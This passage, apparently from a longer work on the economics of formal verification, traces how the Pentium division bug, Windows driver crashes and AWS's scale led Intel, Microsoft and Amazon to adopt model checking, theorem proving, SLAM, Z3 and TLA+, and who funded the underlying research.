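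On 20 December Intel (1994) agreed to replace the chip for any owner who asked. Gwennap had expected the selective policy to cost less than $10 million, and a full recall of the four to five million chips sold to cost more than $1 billion. Analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Intel, in Shift, to Offer Free Replacement of Flawed Chip* put the cost of the new policy at $150 million to $800 million. Intel's 1994 annual report records a charge of $475 million for replacing chips and writing off inventory. Quarterly profit fell to $372 million from $594 million a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Takes $475-Million Earnings Hit* (1995), although Pentium sales stayed strong.

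Shirriff believes that Nicely was the only person who noticed the fault in real work. If so, Intel lost far more than its customers did, whereas the firm in the invented example at the start bore only a fifth of the damage. Ken Shoemaker, a Pentium engineer, thought the fault caused such an outcry because it was easy to reproduce. Any owner could prove that a chip was faulty by typing Coe's division into a spreadsheet and seeing the wrong answer. Under the new policy, owners did not have to prove that the fault had harmed them.

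Correcting the fault was expensive because Intel had to replace the chips themselves. Owners had to take their computers to a service centre, and Gwennap estimated $100 for shipping and labour on top of $150 for each new chip. A software maker, by contrast, can send a correction to every customer at very little cost per copy. Programmers found a way to avoid the Pentium fault in software. When a divisor might trigger the fault, the program multiplies both numbers by 7/8 before dividing. But this protected only people who obtained new versions of their programs.

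The difference between chips and software has narrowed somewhat, because some chip defects can now be corrected after sale. The Pentium's microcode, the low-level instructions stored inside the processor, was permanent. From 1995, Intel's processors could load small corrections to their microcode when the computer started. These corrections can't fix every fault in the circuits. Intel was also making more chips, and *Chips with Confidence*, a 2016 Intel talk, reports a 2003 estimate that a similar defect could by then have cost $12 billion.

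### What chip makers already had

IBM had a model checker called RuleBase in 1993, a year before the Pentium scandal, according to *Formal Verification (FV) in Chip Design* (Singhal, 2025). Bell Laboratories had developed another, COSPAN, and the design-software company Cadence later sold a commercial version. Intel's work began in about 1993, judging by the title of *Fifteen Years of Formal Property Verification in Intel* (Fix, 2008). These companies drew on research from the 1980s.

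Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson invented model checking in 1981, at about the same time as Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France. The first model checkers examined states one by one, which limited them to small designs. Chip makers needed a more compact way to represent what a circuit can do, and Randal Bryant published one in 1986.

Bryant's binary decision diagram is a flow chart for a yes-or-no function. Each step tests one input bit, and every path tests the bits in the same order before ending at "true" or "false". The method merges any parts of the chart that would give the same results. For a circuit that reports whether an odd number of its 64 inputs are 1, a full table of behaviour has about 1.8 × 10^19 rows. The flow chart has only 127 steps in total, because the only thing it must record along the way is whether the count so far is odd or even.

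Two circuits that compute the same function have identical diagrams if both diagrams use the same order of questions. A computer can therefore compare the circuits without trying any inputs. For some functions, including multiplication, the diagrams become enormous whatever the order.

In 1987 Kenneth McMillan combined these diagrams with model checking. Singhal's lecture gives the example of a circuit with three bits of memory, and so eight possible states. The circuit starts in state 000. One cycle later it may also be in 001 or 010, and a cycle after that in 100 or 101. Further cycles add no new states. The designer wants to be sure that the circuit never enters state 011, and this is proved because 011 is not among the states the circuit can reach.

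An older model checker would have listed the five states, but a symbolic model checker stores one formula that is true of only those five: the middle bit is 0, or both the other bits are 0. It then uses the formula to calculate every possible next state in one operation. With three bits this saves nothing, but in a large design a small diagram may represent more states than any computer could list. Clarke, who published the method with McMillan and others in 1990, called it a major breakthrough in his chapter of Grumberg and Veith's *25 Years of Model Checking* (2008).

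### Who paid for the methods

That chapter acknowledges grants from the National Science Foundation, the Army Research Office and the Office of Naval Research, much the same agencies that had supported earlier work on program proof. The Office of Naval Research also paid for Pratt's study of the Pentium bug, so public money helped fund the analysis of a private company's mistake.

Chip companies also contributed through the Semiconductor Research Corporation, a consortium they founded in 1982 to pool money for university research. In 1999 Clarke, Armin Biere and two colleagues introduced bounded model checking, which uses a logic solver instead of decision diagrams to check whether a design can fail within a given number of steps. In Biere's slides, a funding notice beside this work names both the consortium and the National Science Foundation.

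The consortium resembles the joint research institute that Arrow approved of, although companies outside it can still use the published results. The 1999 notice also names a public agency, so the consortium seems to have added to government money for this work rather than replacing it.

### What changed after 1994

Intel's first concerted attempt to verify floating-point circuits, which handle fractions and very large numbers, was essentially a one-off research project on the Pentium Pro, released in 1995. For the Pentium 4, Intel moved the work into its product development organisation, and for the Core 2 it extended verification to almost all the circuits that do calculations. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) report that arithmetic has been a focus of formal verification at Intel since the division bug. This is good evidence that the loss affected what Intel chose to verify.

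It is harder to tell how much the loss increased overall spending. Singhal, who founded a verification company in 1999, remembers Intel, other chip makers and venture capitalists putting money into the field after the bug. But testing was becoming less adequate anyway as designs grew. The Pentium had 3.1 million transistors, and Nvidia's Blackwell chip of 2024 had 208 billion. Chip makers would probably have expanded their use of formal tools without the scandal, though perhaps later and with less attention to arithmetic.

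Intel's competitor AMD also had a reason to act. Its advertisements promised customers they would not have to double-check its chips' maths. AMD had J Moore, Matt Kaufmann and its own engineer Tom Lynch verify the division program of its K5 processor in ACL2, the successor to the Boyer–Moore prover. David Russinoff later used ACL2 to verify floating-point circuits in AMD's Athlon. A proof assistant suits this work because a person can supply the mathematical argument where decision diagrams would grow too large. ACL2 models can also run as programs, so engineers can test the same model that they reason about. *Microcode Verification* describes a model of another processor that simulates about 250,000 low-level instructions a second.

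O'Leary (2009) says in *Theorem Proving in Intel Hardware Design* that Intel's engineers had used model checking together with a theorem prover in production for a decade. John Harrison, also at Intel, used HOL Light, a descendant of Milner's LCF, to prove numerical algorithms correct. Schubert says in *High Level Formal Verification of Next-Generation Microprocessors* that the main aim on the Pentium 4 was to prove designs correct rather than to find bugs.

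### Replacing tests at Intel

Until the late 2000s Intel generally added formal verification to a full programme of testing. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) explains why this looked like poor value. Thorough testing finds most of the bugs and gets the credit. A little formal verification then finds nothing new, while a complete proof is expensive and finds only a few more bugs. Intel's project managers therefore reserved proof for places where a missed defect would be especially visible and costly.

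Intel used proof to verify the Core i7's execution cluster, the part of each processor core that carries out more than 2,700 kinds of low-level instruction. The team did some simple testing early on but dropped the usual campaign of random tests meant to cover every interesting case.

Some instructions combine two 80-bit numbers, which allows far too many pairs to test. Before Intel has a physical chip, its engineers have to test a software simulation. A simulation of the whole processor ran at two or three cycles a second, compared with 2.66 billion for the real chip. All the simulation that a large bank of computers could do before manufacture amounted to no more than a few minutes of real use.

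The verifiers mostly used symbolic simulation, which runs the circuit on variables instead of particular numbers. If the inputs to an AND gate are a and b, its output is the formula "a and b", which covers all four combinations of input values at once. The program then checks whether the output formulas match the specification. When the formulas grow too large, the verifier can mark an irrelevant signal as unknown or divide the problem into cases. People still had to break up the proofs for multiplication and division. The control circuits also needed an invariant, this time with about 800 parts.

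The verification took about twenty person-years. Kaivola and colleagues say the team was about the size of a normal testing team, or slightly larger. More than 500 engineers work on a new processor for two to three years before the first samples, so verification took at most about 2% of that labour.

If a person-year cost Intel $300,000, the project would have cost $6 million. Verification would then be worth buying if it lowered the chance of a serious defect by 1.3 percentage points, assuming the defect would cost $475 million, or by 0.05 points if it would cost $12 billion. The net cost of verification would be less than $6 million, since Intel would otherwise have paid a testing team.

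The calculation leaves out the cost of earlier research. The team reused verification code and experience from previous processors. Their main simulation technique came from Carl-Johan Seger and Randal Bryant, and they wrote their specifications in a language descended from Milner's publicly funded ML. Kaivola and colleagues warn that verification falls behind schedule when engineers have to solve a research problem first. Intel could use proof on a commercial timetable partly because others had already solved many such problems.

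Three bugs still reached the first physical chips, and Intel corrected them before full production. One arose because the specification wrongly treated a signal as unimportant. Another was in a part of the circuit that the verifiers had not reached in time. If two threads on the same core sent a setting at the same moment, one value would be lost. The third was in the agreed procedure for communicating with the memory circuits. The execution cluster followed the procedure correctly, but the procedure gave the wrong result.

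Tests of the whole chip had already caught two more errors that the proofs missed. Three of the five errors came from faulty specifications and two from unfinished work. None came from a proof that wrongly declared a circuit correct. No other major part of the processor had so few bugs in the first chips, although the parts contain different kinds of circuit, so this was not a controlled comparison.

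### How widely designers use formal tools

In 2021, symbolic simulation was still Intel's main method for formally verifying the execution cluster, and Bar Kama and Kaivola described a new use for it, finding security leaks. The Spectre and Meltdown flaws had shown that a processor could give correct answers and still leak one program's secrets to another. Intel's engineers used symbolic simulation to find previously unknown possible leaks. A specification that covered only the results of calculations would not have ruled them out.

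Adoption was slower elsewhere at Intel. In *Making Formal Property Verification Mainstream* (2022), KiranKumar, Seligman and colleagues asked why so few engineers used formal tools despite their advantages. They were explaining why Intel's graphics group had needed a special campaign to spread the tools.

Singhal's lecture suggests some reasons. Writing a complete reference model of what a circuit should do may take as long as designing the circuit. Model checkers may also run out of time. One of his examples is a memory unit that labels requests with 256 tags and keeps the free tags in a list. A tool needs 256 cycles just to reach the state in which the list is empty. An experienced engineer can replace the list with a two-state model that records only whether a single tag is free, and a separate proof shows that the model is a fair substitute. Finding such simplifications takes practice,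 so the licence is only part of the cost.

The three main commercial formal verification tools are Cadence's Jasper, Synopsys's VC Formal and Siemens's Questa. Singhal and Joe Higgins founded Jasper in 1999. Despite the interest that followed the Pentium bug, they could not raise venture capital for several years, and they had more than ten competitors. Nvidia rescued the company in 2002 by investing in return for six future licences. Jasper then raised $7.1 million in venture capital in 2003.

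Jasper's founders competed on ease of use. Singhal jokes that in the early years they made sure no customer compared the speed of their proof engine with anyone else's. For many years they supplied an engineer with the tool, because customers were more willing to pay for finding bugs than for software. Later they hired Niklas Eén, a doctoral student who had worked on the logic solver MiniSat, to rewrite the engine.

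Many of the first commercial tools were built on university software. Singhal names model checkers from Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, a decision-diagram package from the University of Colorado and logic solvers from Chalmers in Sweden. University teams still usually win the model-checking competitions, often with engines that compare well with commercial ones. Vendors improved the tools, especially by making them usable on real designs, but they could draw on a lot of research without paying for it.

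Cadence bought Jasper for $170 million in 2014, a little over a third of what the Pentium bug had cost Intel twenty years earlier. A tool that prevented one such defect would therefore have saved its user more than Jasper's sale price.

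## Windows driver crashes and Microsoft's verification tools

Intel paid to replace its own chips, but around 2000 customers were blaming Microsoft for faults in drivers that other companies had written. In response, Microsoft's research laboratory built an automatic checker for drivers, and it later produced verification tools that anyone could use, including Microsoft's competitors.

### Whose fault was the crash?

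A device driver is a program that lets Windows work with a particular printer, graphics card or other device. Most drivers run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one mistake can crash the whole computer. Ball, Cook and colleagues (2004) recall in *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier* that users blamed Windows for such crashes. About 500 drivers came on a Windows CD, but more than 35,000 were in use on Windows XP, and many of their authors had little experience of kernel programming.

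Drivers are usually said to cause 85% of Windows XP crashes. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (2006), by Ball, Bounimova and colleagues at Microsoft, opens with this figure and cites a University of Washington project. A paper from that project, *Improving the Reliability of Commodity Operating Systems* (Swift, Bershad and Levy, 2005), attributes the figure to a private communication from Rob Short, a Microsoft vice-president, so it came from Microsoft itself.

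Other sources agree that drivers were the main cause, but most give lower figures. Microsoft's *Crash Dump Analysis* attributes 70% of the crashes users had reported by April 2004 to third-party drivers, 10% to hardware and 5% to Microsoft's own code. The other 15% could not be diagnosed because memory was too corrupted. The best independent evidence comes from *Windows XP Kernel Crash Analysis* (Ganapathi, Ganapathi and Patterson, 2006), which covers 2,528 crashes collected from volunteers. Graphics, application, network, sound and storage drivers account for 1,551 (61%) of these, though Microsoft had written some of those drivers. The sample was small and self-selected. The analysis software also sometimes attributed crashes to the kernel when antivirus or firewall products had caused them, so drivers' true share may be higher.

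The drivers' high share of crashes does not mean that drivers were getting worse. Howlett reported in the magazine *Computing* that Microsoft had attributed 29% of crashes in the older Windows NT to the operating system itself. Simpson (2003) says in *Windows XP Embedded with Service Pack 1 Reliability* that Microsoft then made the core of Windows more reliable, which would have raised the drivers' share of the remaining crashes.

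A company that wrote a faulty driver could escape much of the blame, so it had less reason to look for the fault. Microsoft wanted these faults found but did not control the code, so it needed a tool that it could give to thousands of outside programmers, most of whom would never learn to write a proof.

### How SLAM checks a lock

Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani began the SLAM project at Microsoft Research in early 2000. Ball had worked on program analysis and Rajamani on verifying hardware. They wanted to check whether a driver follows the kernel's rules, such as the rule for locks. A lock prevents two parts of the system from changing the same data at once, and a driver must acquire and release it in strict alternation. Here is a fragment of a driver, simplified from an example in *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* (2011):

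```
if x > 0 then acquire the lock
count := count + 1
if x > 0 then release the lock
```

The code is correct, because x does not change between the two tests. SLAM has to establish this without trying every value of x.

1. It adds the rule to the program. A new variable, "locked", starts as false, becomes true when the driver acquires the lock and becomes false when the driver releases it. Acquiring a lock that is already locked, or releasing one that is not, leads to a special error state. SLAM now only has to find out whether the program can reach that state.
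2. It abstracts the program, keeping the order of the steps but replacing all the data with true/false variables. At first the only such variable is "locked". The line about "count" does nothing in this version, and since the abstraction contains no information about x, each test can go either way.
3. It model-checks the abstraction, using binary decision diagrams like those that chip makers use. The model checker finds a path to the error: skip the first line's "acquire", then carry out the third line's "release".
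4. It tests whether the real driver could follow that path. Skipping the "acquire" requires x ≤ 0, and carrying out the "release" requires x > 0. A theorem prover finds that no value of x satisfies both, so this is a false alarm.
5. It refines the abstraction. The contradiction depended on whether x > 0, so SLAM adds a second true/false variable for that statement and returns to step 3. Both tests now have to give the same result, and the model checker finds no path to the error.

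The abstraction can do everything the driver can do, and some things the driver cannot, so if the abstraction has no path to an error, the driver has none either. The driver therefore obeys the rule for every value of x.

If the programmer had typed x ≥ 0 in the last line, the prover in step 4 would look for a number with x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, and would find x = 0. SLAM would then report a real bug and show the programmer the path that leads to it.

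Researchers call this method counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. Robert Kurshan had described the idea by 1994, and Edmund Clarke and his colleagues automated it for hardware at about the same time as SLAM did for software. Software is harder because it can have infinitely many states, and SLAM may keep adding variables without ever reaching an answer.

### From SLAM to the Static Driver Verifier

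In March 2001 SLAM found its first real bug, in a floppy-disk driver. A manager in the Windows division had supplied the driver as a test, knowing it contained a fault. Only a few experts could use SLAM then. To turn it into a product, called the Static Driver Verifier, the team needed many more rules and a model of Windows.

SLAM needed a model of Windows because a driver is not a complete program. Windows calls the driver's routines, and the driver requests memory and other services from Windows. In the team's simplified model, a request may succeed or fail, and SLAM checks both outcomes each time. This covers the rare failures that testers find hard to produce.

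Ball and colleagues ran the Static Driver Verifier on 126 drivers with more than 60 rules and found several errors in almost every driver. They investigated some of the reports with the programmers responsible, who accepted 75% to 80% as real bugs. The false alarms all came from mistakes in the rules or in the model of Windows.

According to *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, 90% of the defects that the 2009 version of the tool reported in drivers of the older type were real, as were 98% of those in a newer, simpler type. The tool failed to give an answer in 3.5% of checks on the older type and 0.04% on the newer. During the development of Windows 7, Microsoft applied it after all its other tools, and it still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers. Microsoft fixed all of those in its own drivers.

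Microsoft employees reported these results, mostly for drivers that Microsoft wrote or supplied as samples. The company had no reliable data on how many bugs the tool found in other firms' drivers, which were the original problem. At a conference for driver developers in 2003, almost every participant who tried it on their own code found at least one bug. That is encouraging but does not show how many crashes the tool prevented.

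Microsoft also tested drivers as they ran, told manufacturers which ones were crashing, and designed a simpler driver interface that was easier to use correctly. Two less thorough bug-finding tools, PREfix and PREfast, found more than 12% of the bugs that Microsoft fixed before releasing Windows Server 2003. Researchers at the University of Washington isolated drivers so that a failure in one would not crash the kernel. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists a National Science Foundation award for that work.

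### Why a narrow property was affordable

The Static Driver Verifier checks whether a driver follows certain rules, but not whether it does its job, such as printing. A driver that did nothing could satisfy many of these rules, much as a program that divides nothing can meet Hoare's specification for division. The checks take much less work because they don't have to prove that the driver does its job.

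To check one lock in a 100,000-line driver, SLAM may need to track only one true/false variable, which gives about 200,000 combinations of line and value. Tracking a single 32-bit number instead would give more than four billion combinations for each line. In one trial, an eight-core computer checked 100 drivers against 80 rules in about 30 hours, or less than two minutes of one core's time per check. The method works less well for rules that depend on complicated data, and SLAM could not handle programs with hundreds of thousands of lines or fully analyze code running in parallel.

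Microsoft could also reuse each rule on thousands of drivers. The first rules took years to refine, and a senior manager complained that writing them required a PhD. Later the team produced guidelines that ordinary engineers could follow. Formal verification experts wrote only 60 of the about 210 rules in the 2009 version. Some rules also improved the design of Windows. When the designers of the newer driver interface could not express a rule naturally, they tried to simplify the interface.

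At the start of 2004, six people in the Windows division worked full-time on the tool. At the $300,000 per person-year assumed earlier for Intel, they would have cost $1.8 million a year, or about $50 for each of the 35,000 drivers in use. No maker of a single driver would have paid for such a team, but Microsoft could spread the cost over all of Windows.

### What SLAM took from public research

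SLAM's central technique is predicate abstraction, which reduces a program to true/false statements about its data. Susanne Graf and Hassen Saïdi published it in 1997 at Verimag, a public research laboratory in Grenoble. Ball, Rajamani and their colleagues extended it to the C language, including its procedures and pointers (variables that hold the addresses of other data).

The software also drew on work from universities and a public research institute. Ball and colleagues wrote most of SLAM in OCaml, a descendant of Robin Milner's ML developed at Inria, France's national institute for computing research. They took their decision-diagram package from the University of Colorado. Doctoral students from Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Washington and Stanford spent summers on the project, and one of them built much of the first abstraction tool with a fellow intern. Universities had trained these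 students, often with public grants, before Microsoft paid them.

SLAM relied on a theorem prover, and its first one, Simplify, came from a corporate laboratory that had belonged to Digital, then Compaq, then Hewlett-Packard. Simplify's licence did not allow Microsoft to distribute it, so in 2003 the SLAM team wrote a replacement with the help of a Carnegie Mellon student.

Ideas also went back to the universities. After summers at Microsoft, one student helped start a rival software model checker at Berkeley and another started one at Carnegie Mellon. In 2011 the main conference on computer-aided verification gave Ball and Rajamani its award for showing that the techniques worked "on real programs", according to the citation reproduced by Microsoft.

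### Z3, Terminator and Project Everest

Microsoft's larger contribution was Z3, an SMT solver used well beyond drivers. Leonardo de Moura and Nikolaj Bjørner wrote it at Microsoft Research, and by 2011 SLAM was using it. De Moura had previously built solvers at SRI International, which had relied on government contracts for its early work on secure systems.

Z3 divides a problem between a general search and specialist procedures for arithmetic, arrays and other kinds of data. Suppose x and y must meet three requirements: x = y, x + y = 0, and either x or y is greater than 0. The search first tries x > 0, but the arithmetic procedure works out from the two equations that x must be 0. The search then tries y > 0, which fails because y must also be 0. Z3 therefore reports that no values of x and y meet all three requirements.

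Many verification tools need to answer questions of this kind, so a better solver improves all of them. Microsoft published Z3's source code in 2012, and in 2015 it adopted a licence that lets anyone put Z3 into a product without paying. Amazon later used Z3 heavily.

SLAM looks for errors that appear after a finite number of steps, so it cannot detect a driver that waits for ever. In 327 of the 2,528 crashes that Ganapathi and colleagues collected, about 13%, a driver had become stuck in this way, often because of a hardware problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide for every program whether it will stop, but Terminator, a tool built by Byron Cook of Microsoft, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko, can decide for many real programs.

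A driver might have several packets to send and a limited number of tries for each. On every pass through its loop, it either sends a packet and resets the number of tries, or fails and has one try fewer. It stops when it runs out of packets or tries. Neither number falls on every pass, so the simple termination argument for Hoare's division loop does not work here.

Terminator starts with a possible measure of progress, such as the number of packets left, and searches for a run of the loop that does not reduce it. Here it finds a failed attempt to send a packet, which reduces the number of tries left, so it adds that number as a second measure. It then checks that at least one of the two numbers has fallen between any two visits to the top of the loop, however far apart. This holds because there are fewer packets left if the driver has sent one in between, and fewer tries left if it has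 not. Podelski and Rybalchenko had proved in 2004 that this condition guarantees that a loop stops, provided that none of the measures can fall for ever. Terminator uses the same cycle as SLAM of guessing, finding a counterexample and refining, but applies it to an argument for termination.

The underlying theorem came from the Max Planck Institute for Computer Science, a publicly funded institute in Germany. Podelski had spent a sabbatical with the SLAM team, so Microsoft's willingness to host visitors probably helped it find a use for his work.

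In 2016, Microsoft Research, Inria and Carnegie Mellon began a more ambitious effort, Project Everest, to build verified versions of the software that protects web traffic. Its programmers wrote much of the code in F*, a language that lets them write a program's specification alongside its code, and used Z3 to prove most of the individual steps. Another tool translated the verified program into ordinary C. The proofs for the cryptographic code show that it gives correct results and uses memory safely, and they rule out some ways in which the time a calculation takes could reveal a secret key.

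Parts of Everest are in wide use, though it did not replace all the software for secure web traffic. Mozilla put some of the verified cryptography into Firefox in 2017, and Python's developers adopted more of it in 2025. Microsoft uses verified code from the project to check incoming data in the software that runs virtual machines in its cloud.

These projects are the strongest evidence in the history of formal verification that a company will pay for foundational research. Microsoft employed people for years to develop general methods, let them publish, and gave away software that helped its competitors. It had so many products that it could use one advance many times. For example, it used Z3 in its driver checker, security testing and verified cryptography. Publication also helped Microsoft recruit, as SLAM's early papers attracted applicants whom the Windows division later hired.

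Public money still paid for an important share of the work. The French state and the European Research Council supported Inria's part of Everest, and Terminator relied on a theorem from a public institute. Microsoft extended existing open research, which weakens its record as evidence that a company would have created the field by itself.

### The laboratory behind the tools

Few companies could have afforded to do the same. In the year to June 2000, Microsoft made an operating profit of about $11 billion on sales of $23 billion. By 2004 its central research organisation had more than 600 researchers in five laboratories, whom it judged on their contributions to science as well as to Microsoft. It could afford to run three projects on the same driver problem in friendly competition. SLAM took almost four years to go from its first technical report to a version that outside programmers could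 try.

Even then, the project depended on a few managers. Ball and colleagues say that in early 2003 most people in the Windows division did not know whether the driver tool was a success and wanted someone else to tell them. Byron Cook, who had joined the division to work on it, arranged a meeting with Rob Short, the vice-president whose 85% figure became well known. Short approved more staff and machines. If he had refused, the tool might well have remained a research prototype.

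Microsoft closed its Silicon Valley research laboratory in September 2014, during company-wide job cuts. The laboratory had supplied a logic solver for SLAM's new theorem prover, and its staff included Leslie Lamport, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, six months earlier. Microsoft kept Lamport but dismissed many of his colleagues. It had just reported an annual profit of $22 billion, so a company can cut good research even when it has plenty of money. Cook left for Amazon at about that time, and de Moura, who had started the Lean proof assistant at Microsoft, followed him some years later.

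Corral, a newer program based on an SMT solver, replaced SLAM in Windows 8.1, as *Powering the Static Driver Verifier using Corral* (2014) describes. Corral explores a program only up to a chosen limit, so it can miss errors beyond that limit. Microsoft has since dropped the Static Driver Verifier, which is not in the driver kit for the 2024 edition of Windows 11. Microsoft now recommends CodeQL, which searches code for patterns that suggest bugs but does not try to prove that there are none.

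Microsoft still pays for proofs about cryptography. In June 2025 it announced that it was using the programming language Rust to rewrite parts of SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and Microsoft's cloud services. It is verifying the new code with the proof assistant Lean and with Aeneas, a tool developed with Inria that translates Rust programs into a form Lean can handle. Cryptographic code is short, has an exact specification and changes slowly, and an error in it could expose every product that uses the library.

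## How Amazon Web Services came to use formal methods

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage over the internet, began using formal methods in 2011. Its own engineers used them to model internal designs, whereas Microsoft had built its driver checker for thousands of outside programmers. The AWS engineers had found that testing missed errors that were very unlikely on any one request but almost certain to occur at AWS's scale.

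### Rare events at a million requests a second

AWS opened its storage service, S3, in 2006. Within seven years, S3 held two trillion objects and regularly handled 1.1 million requests a second. At that rate, a fault that occurs once in a billion requests appears about every 15 minutes, and a one-in-a-trillion fault appears every ten or eleven days. A tester who tried a million requests a day would wait almost three years, on average, to see the more common fault and more than 2,700 years to see the rarer one.

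Six AWS engineers reported in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) that subtle errors were getting through the company's design reviews, code reviews, stress tests and deliberately caused failures. Some of the most dangerous were design errors, in which programmers had correctly coded a plan that failed under an improbable combination of events. AWS could limit the damage from many bugs by detecting the symptoms and restarting, but a restart can't bring back data that a customer has lost. Intel had faced a similar difficulty with chips that it could not correct after sale.

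### A replication protocol with a hidden flaw

The engineers chose TLA+, a language for describing a design precisely enough for a model checker to search its possible states. In an invented example, a storage service keeps copies of each piece of data on three servers, A, B and C, and follows four rules.

- **Store:** the client sends new data to all three servers, and any working server may receive it. The client stops sending once the system confirms the data.
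- **Confirm:** when two working servers hold the data, the system tells the client that it is safe.
- **Fail:** if all three servers are working, one of them may lose its disk.
- **Recover:** the failed server gets a blank disk and copies the contents of either of the other two.

The designer wants at least one working server to always hold the data once the system has confirmed it. This seems to follow from the rules, because two servers hold the data and only one can be down at a time.

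In TLA+, an engineer writes each rule as a formula about the state before and after a step, using a prime (') for the new value. If B recovers by copying C, the formula is holds[B]' = holds[C], together with a statement that A and C stay as they were. The engineer states the desired property in the same language. TLC, the model checker for TLA+, then applies the rules in every possible order. This model has at most 40 states, and TLC soon finds one that breaks the property:

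1. A stores the data.
2. B stores the data.
3. The system confirms it.
4. B loses its disk.
5. B recovers by copying C, which never received the data.
6. A loses its disk.

No server now holds the data, although two servers were working at every moment. No shorter sequence causes the loss. A test would pass if B happened to copy A or if C received the data in time.

The designer can repair the protocol by making a recovering server copy from both of the others. At least two servers then hold confirmed data when all three are working, and at least one working server does when another is down. Every rule keeps this true, so it is an invariant, like the one for Hoare's division loop. The designer does not have to find the invariant, because TLC can visit every state of a model this small. But its check covers only three servers and one piece of data.

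### What the engineers found

Tim Rath designed the replication system for DynamoDB, a database that AWS launched in January 2012. He tested it with simulated network failures and wrote informal proofs, which exposed several bugs. He then learned TLA+ and modelled the design in a couple of weeks. Running on ten machines, the TLA+ model checker, TLC, found a bug that could lose customers' data. The shortest sequence leading to it had 35 steps. If only two things could happen at each step, there would be 34 billion sequences of that length.

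Newcombe and colleagues list six of the models that AWS engineers wrote.

| What they modelled | Lines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S3: network algorithm | 804 | Two bugs, then others in proposed optimisations |
| S3: moving data between machines | 645 | One bug, then another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB: replication and group membership | 939 | Three bugs |
| EBS (virtual disks): volume management | 102 | Three bugs |
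| Lock manager: shared data structure | 223 | No bugs found, but one missed |
| Lock manager: replication | 318 | One bug |

Models totalling about 3,000 lines exposed ten bugs in existing designs. The model checker TLC missed the bug in the shared data structure because nobody had configured it to check liveness, the property that a system eventually does what it should.

Engineers typically needed two to three weeks to learn TLA+ and get useful results, and some did it in their own time. Bogdan Munteanu took two weeks to learn the language and model an algorithm with a known bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. TLC found the bug in seconds. He then modelled the fix that his team had already reviewed, and TLC showed that the bug could still occur.

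Three weeks of an engineer's time costs about $17,000 at the $300,000 per person-year assumed earlier for Intel. If losing customers' data would cost AWS $10 million, a model that cut the risk by 0.2 percentage points would more than pay for itself. By comparison, Intel's proof for one part of a processor took twenty person-years.

AWS's models took so little effort partly because they covered only the design, not the code. When engineers asked how they could know the code matched the model, Newcombe and colleagues answered, "we do not know." The Orange Book's A1 rating had the same gap. The gap mattered less at AWS because its engineers were looking for bugs in their own designs, not certifying a product for buyers, and the bugs they found were real even if the code had others.

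### How Newcombe persuaded his colleagues

AWS took up formal methods without a public disaster like the Pentium bug to force it. Chris Newcombe was dissatisfied with several systems he had designed or reviewed, but he assumed, like most engineers, that formal methods worked only on tiny problems. He changed his mind when he read that Pamela Zave had used a modelling language called Alloy to find serious bugs in Chord, a prize-winning protocol from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Alloy could not easily express the data structures AWS used, so he kept looking and found TLA+ in the appendix of a paper by its inventor, Leslie Lamport.

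Newcombe's colleagues had no time for a new method until they urgently needed one for DynamoDB. After TLA+ succeeded there, Newcombe and his allies gave a talk called "Debugging Designs". They described TLA+ as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" and at first avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof". A team working on S3 asked for help straight away. Managers began to promote TLA+ after it found bugs in S3 too, and by 2015 they were setting aside engineers' time for it in their annual plans.

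The evidence comes from enthusiasts inside the company, who offer no comparison with similar projects that did not use formal models. Still, finding a bug that would have lost data is a concrete result, and managers could see it before they had spent much.

### Who had paid for TLA+

Companies paid for most of the research behind the language TLA+. Leslie Lamport began work on it at a research laboratory of Digital, the computer maker that cancelled the VAX security kernel, and later moved to Microsoft, according to the publisher's biography *Leslie Lamport* (InformIT). *Specifying and verifying systems with TLA+* (Lamport, Matthews and colleagues, 2002) reported that Digital and its buyer, Compaq, had used the language mainly on protocols that keep processors' separate copies of memory consistent.

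Lamport started from the temporal logic that Amir Pnueli had brought into computer science in the 1970s. In *The Specification Language TLA+*, Lamport (2008) explains one of his additions with the example of a clock that shows only the hour. A clock that also shows minutes should meet the same specification, but its hour changes only on every 60th step. The logic therefore has to permit steps that change none of the specification's variables, which lets an engineer check a detailed design against a simpler one. Lamport developed TLA+ for engineers whose systems were too large to prove correct in full.

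TLA+ therefore shows that foundational research in this field does not always need public money. Private laboratories paid for years of work on a logic and a language, and published the results. But they captured little of the value. Digital no longer existed when Amazon took up TLA+, and Microsoft, Lamport's employer by then, competes with AWS. Microsoft Research's *TLA+ Foundation aims to bring math-based software modeling to the mainstream* reports that AWS, Microsoft and Oracle became founding members of a foundation to look after the language in 2023.

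### Closer to the code

*Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) reports that many engineers struggled with TLA+ once AWS tried to spread it beyond the first teams. The learning time of two to three weeks reported in 2015 was probably that of keen early users. Since 2019 AWS has developed another language, P, which describes a system the way Amazon's programmers already thought about their services, as a set of machines that send each other messages.

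Until 2020, a program that replaced an object in S3 and read it back at once could get the old version. That year AWS began to guarantee that it would get the new one. The S3 team used model checking in P to remove several design errors before making the change. PObserve, a tool built in 2023, helps check that code matches its model. It compares logs from a running system with the behaviour the P model allows, so it can detect a departure from the design only if the logs show it.

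AWS checked the actual code of ShardStore, the software that writes S3's data to disk. Amazon Science's *AWS team wins best-paper award for work on automated reasoning* (2021) explains the method. ShardStore tracks the location of data with a complicated structure spread across memory and disk. Programmers wrote a reference model, a simple table that should always return the same results. A tool generates random sequences of operations, such as saving, deleting and reading, and runs them on both. If the results differ, it shortens the sequence to isolate the cause. The tool favours operations on the same data, because reading one item can't reveal that another was saved incorrectly.

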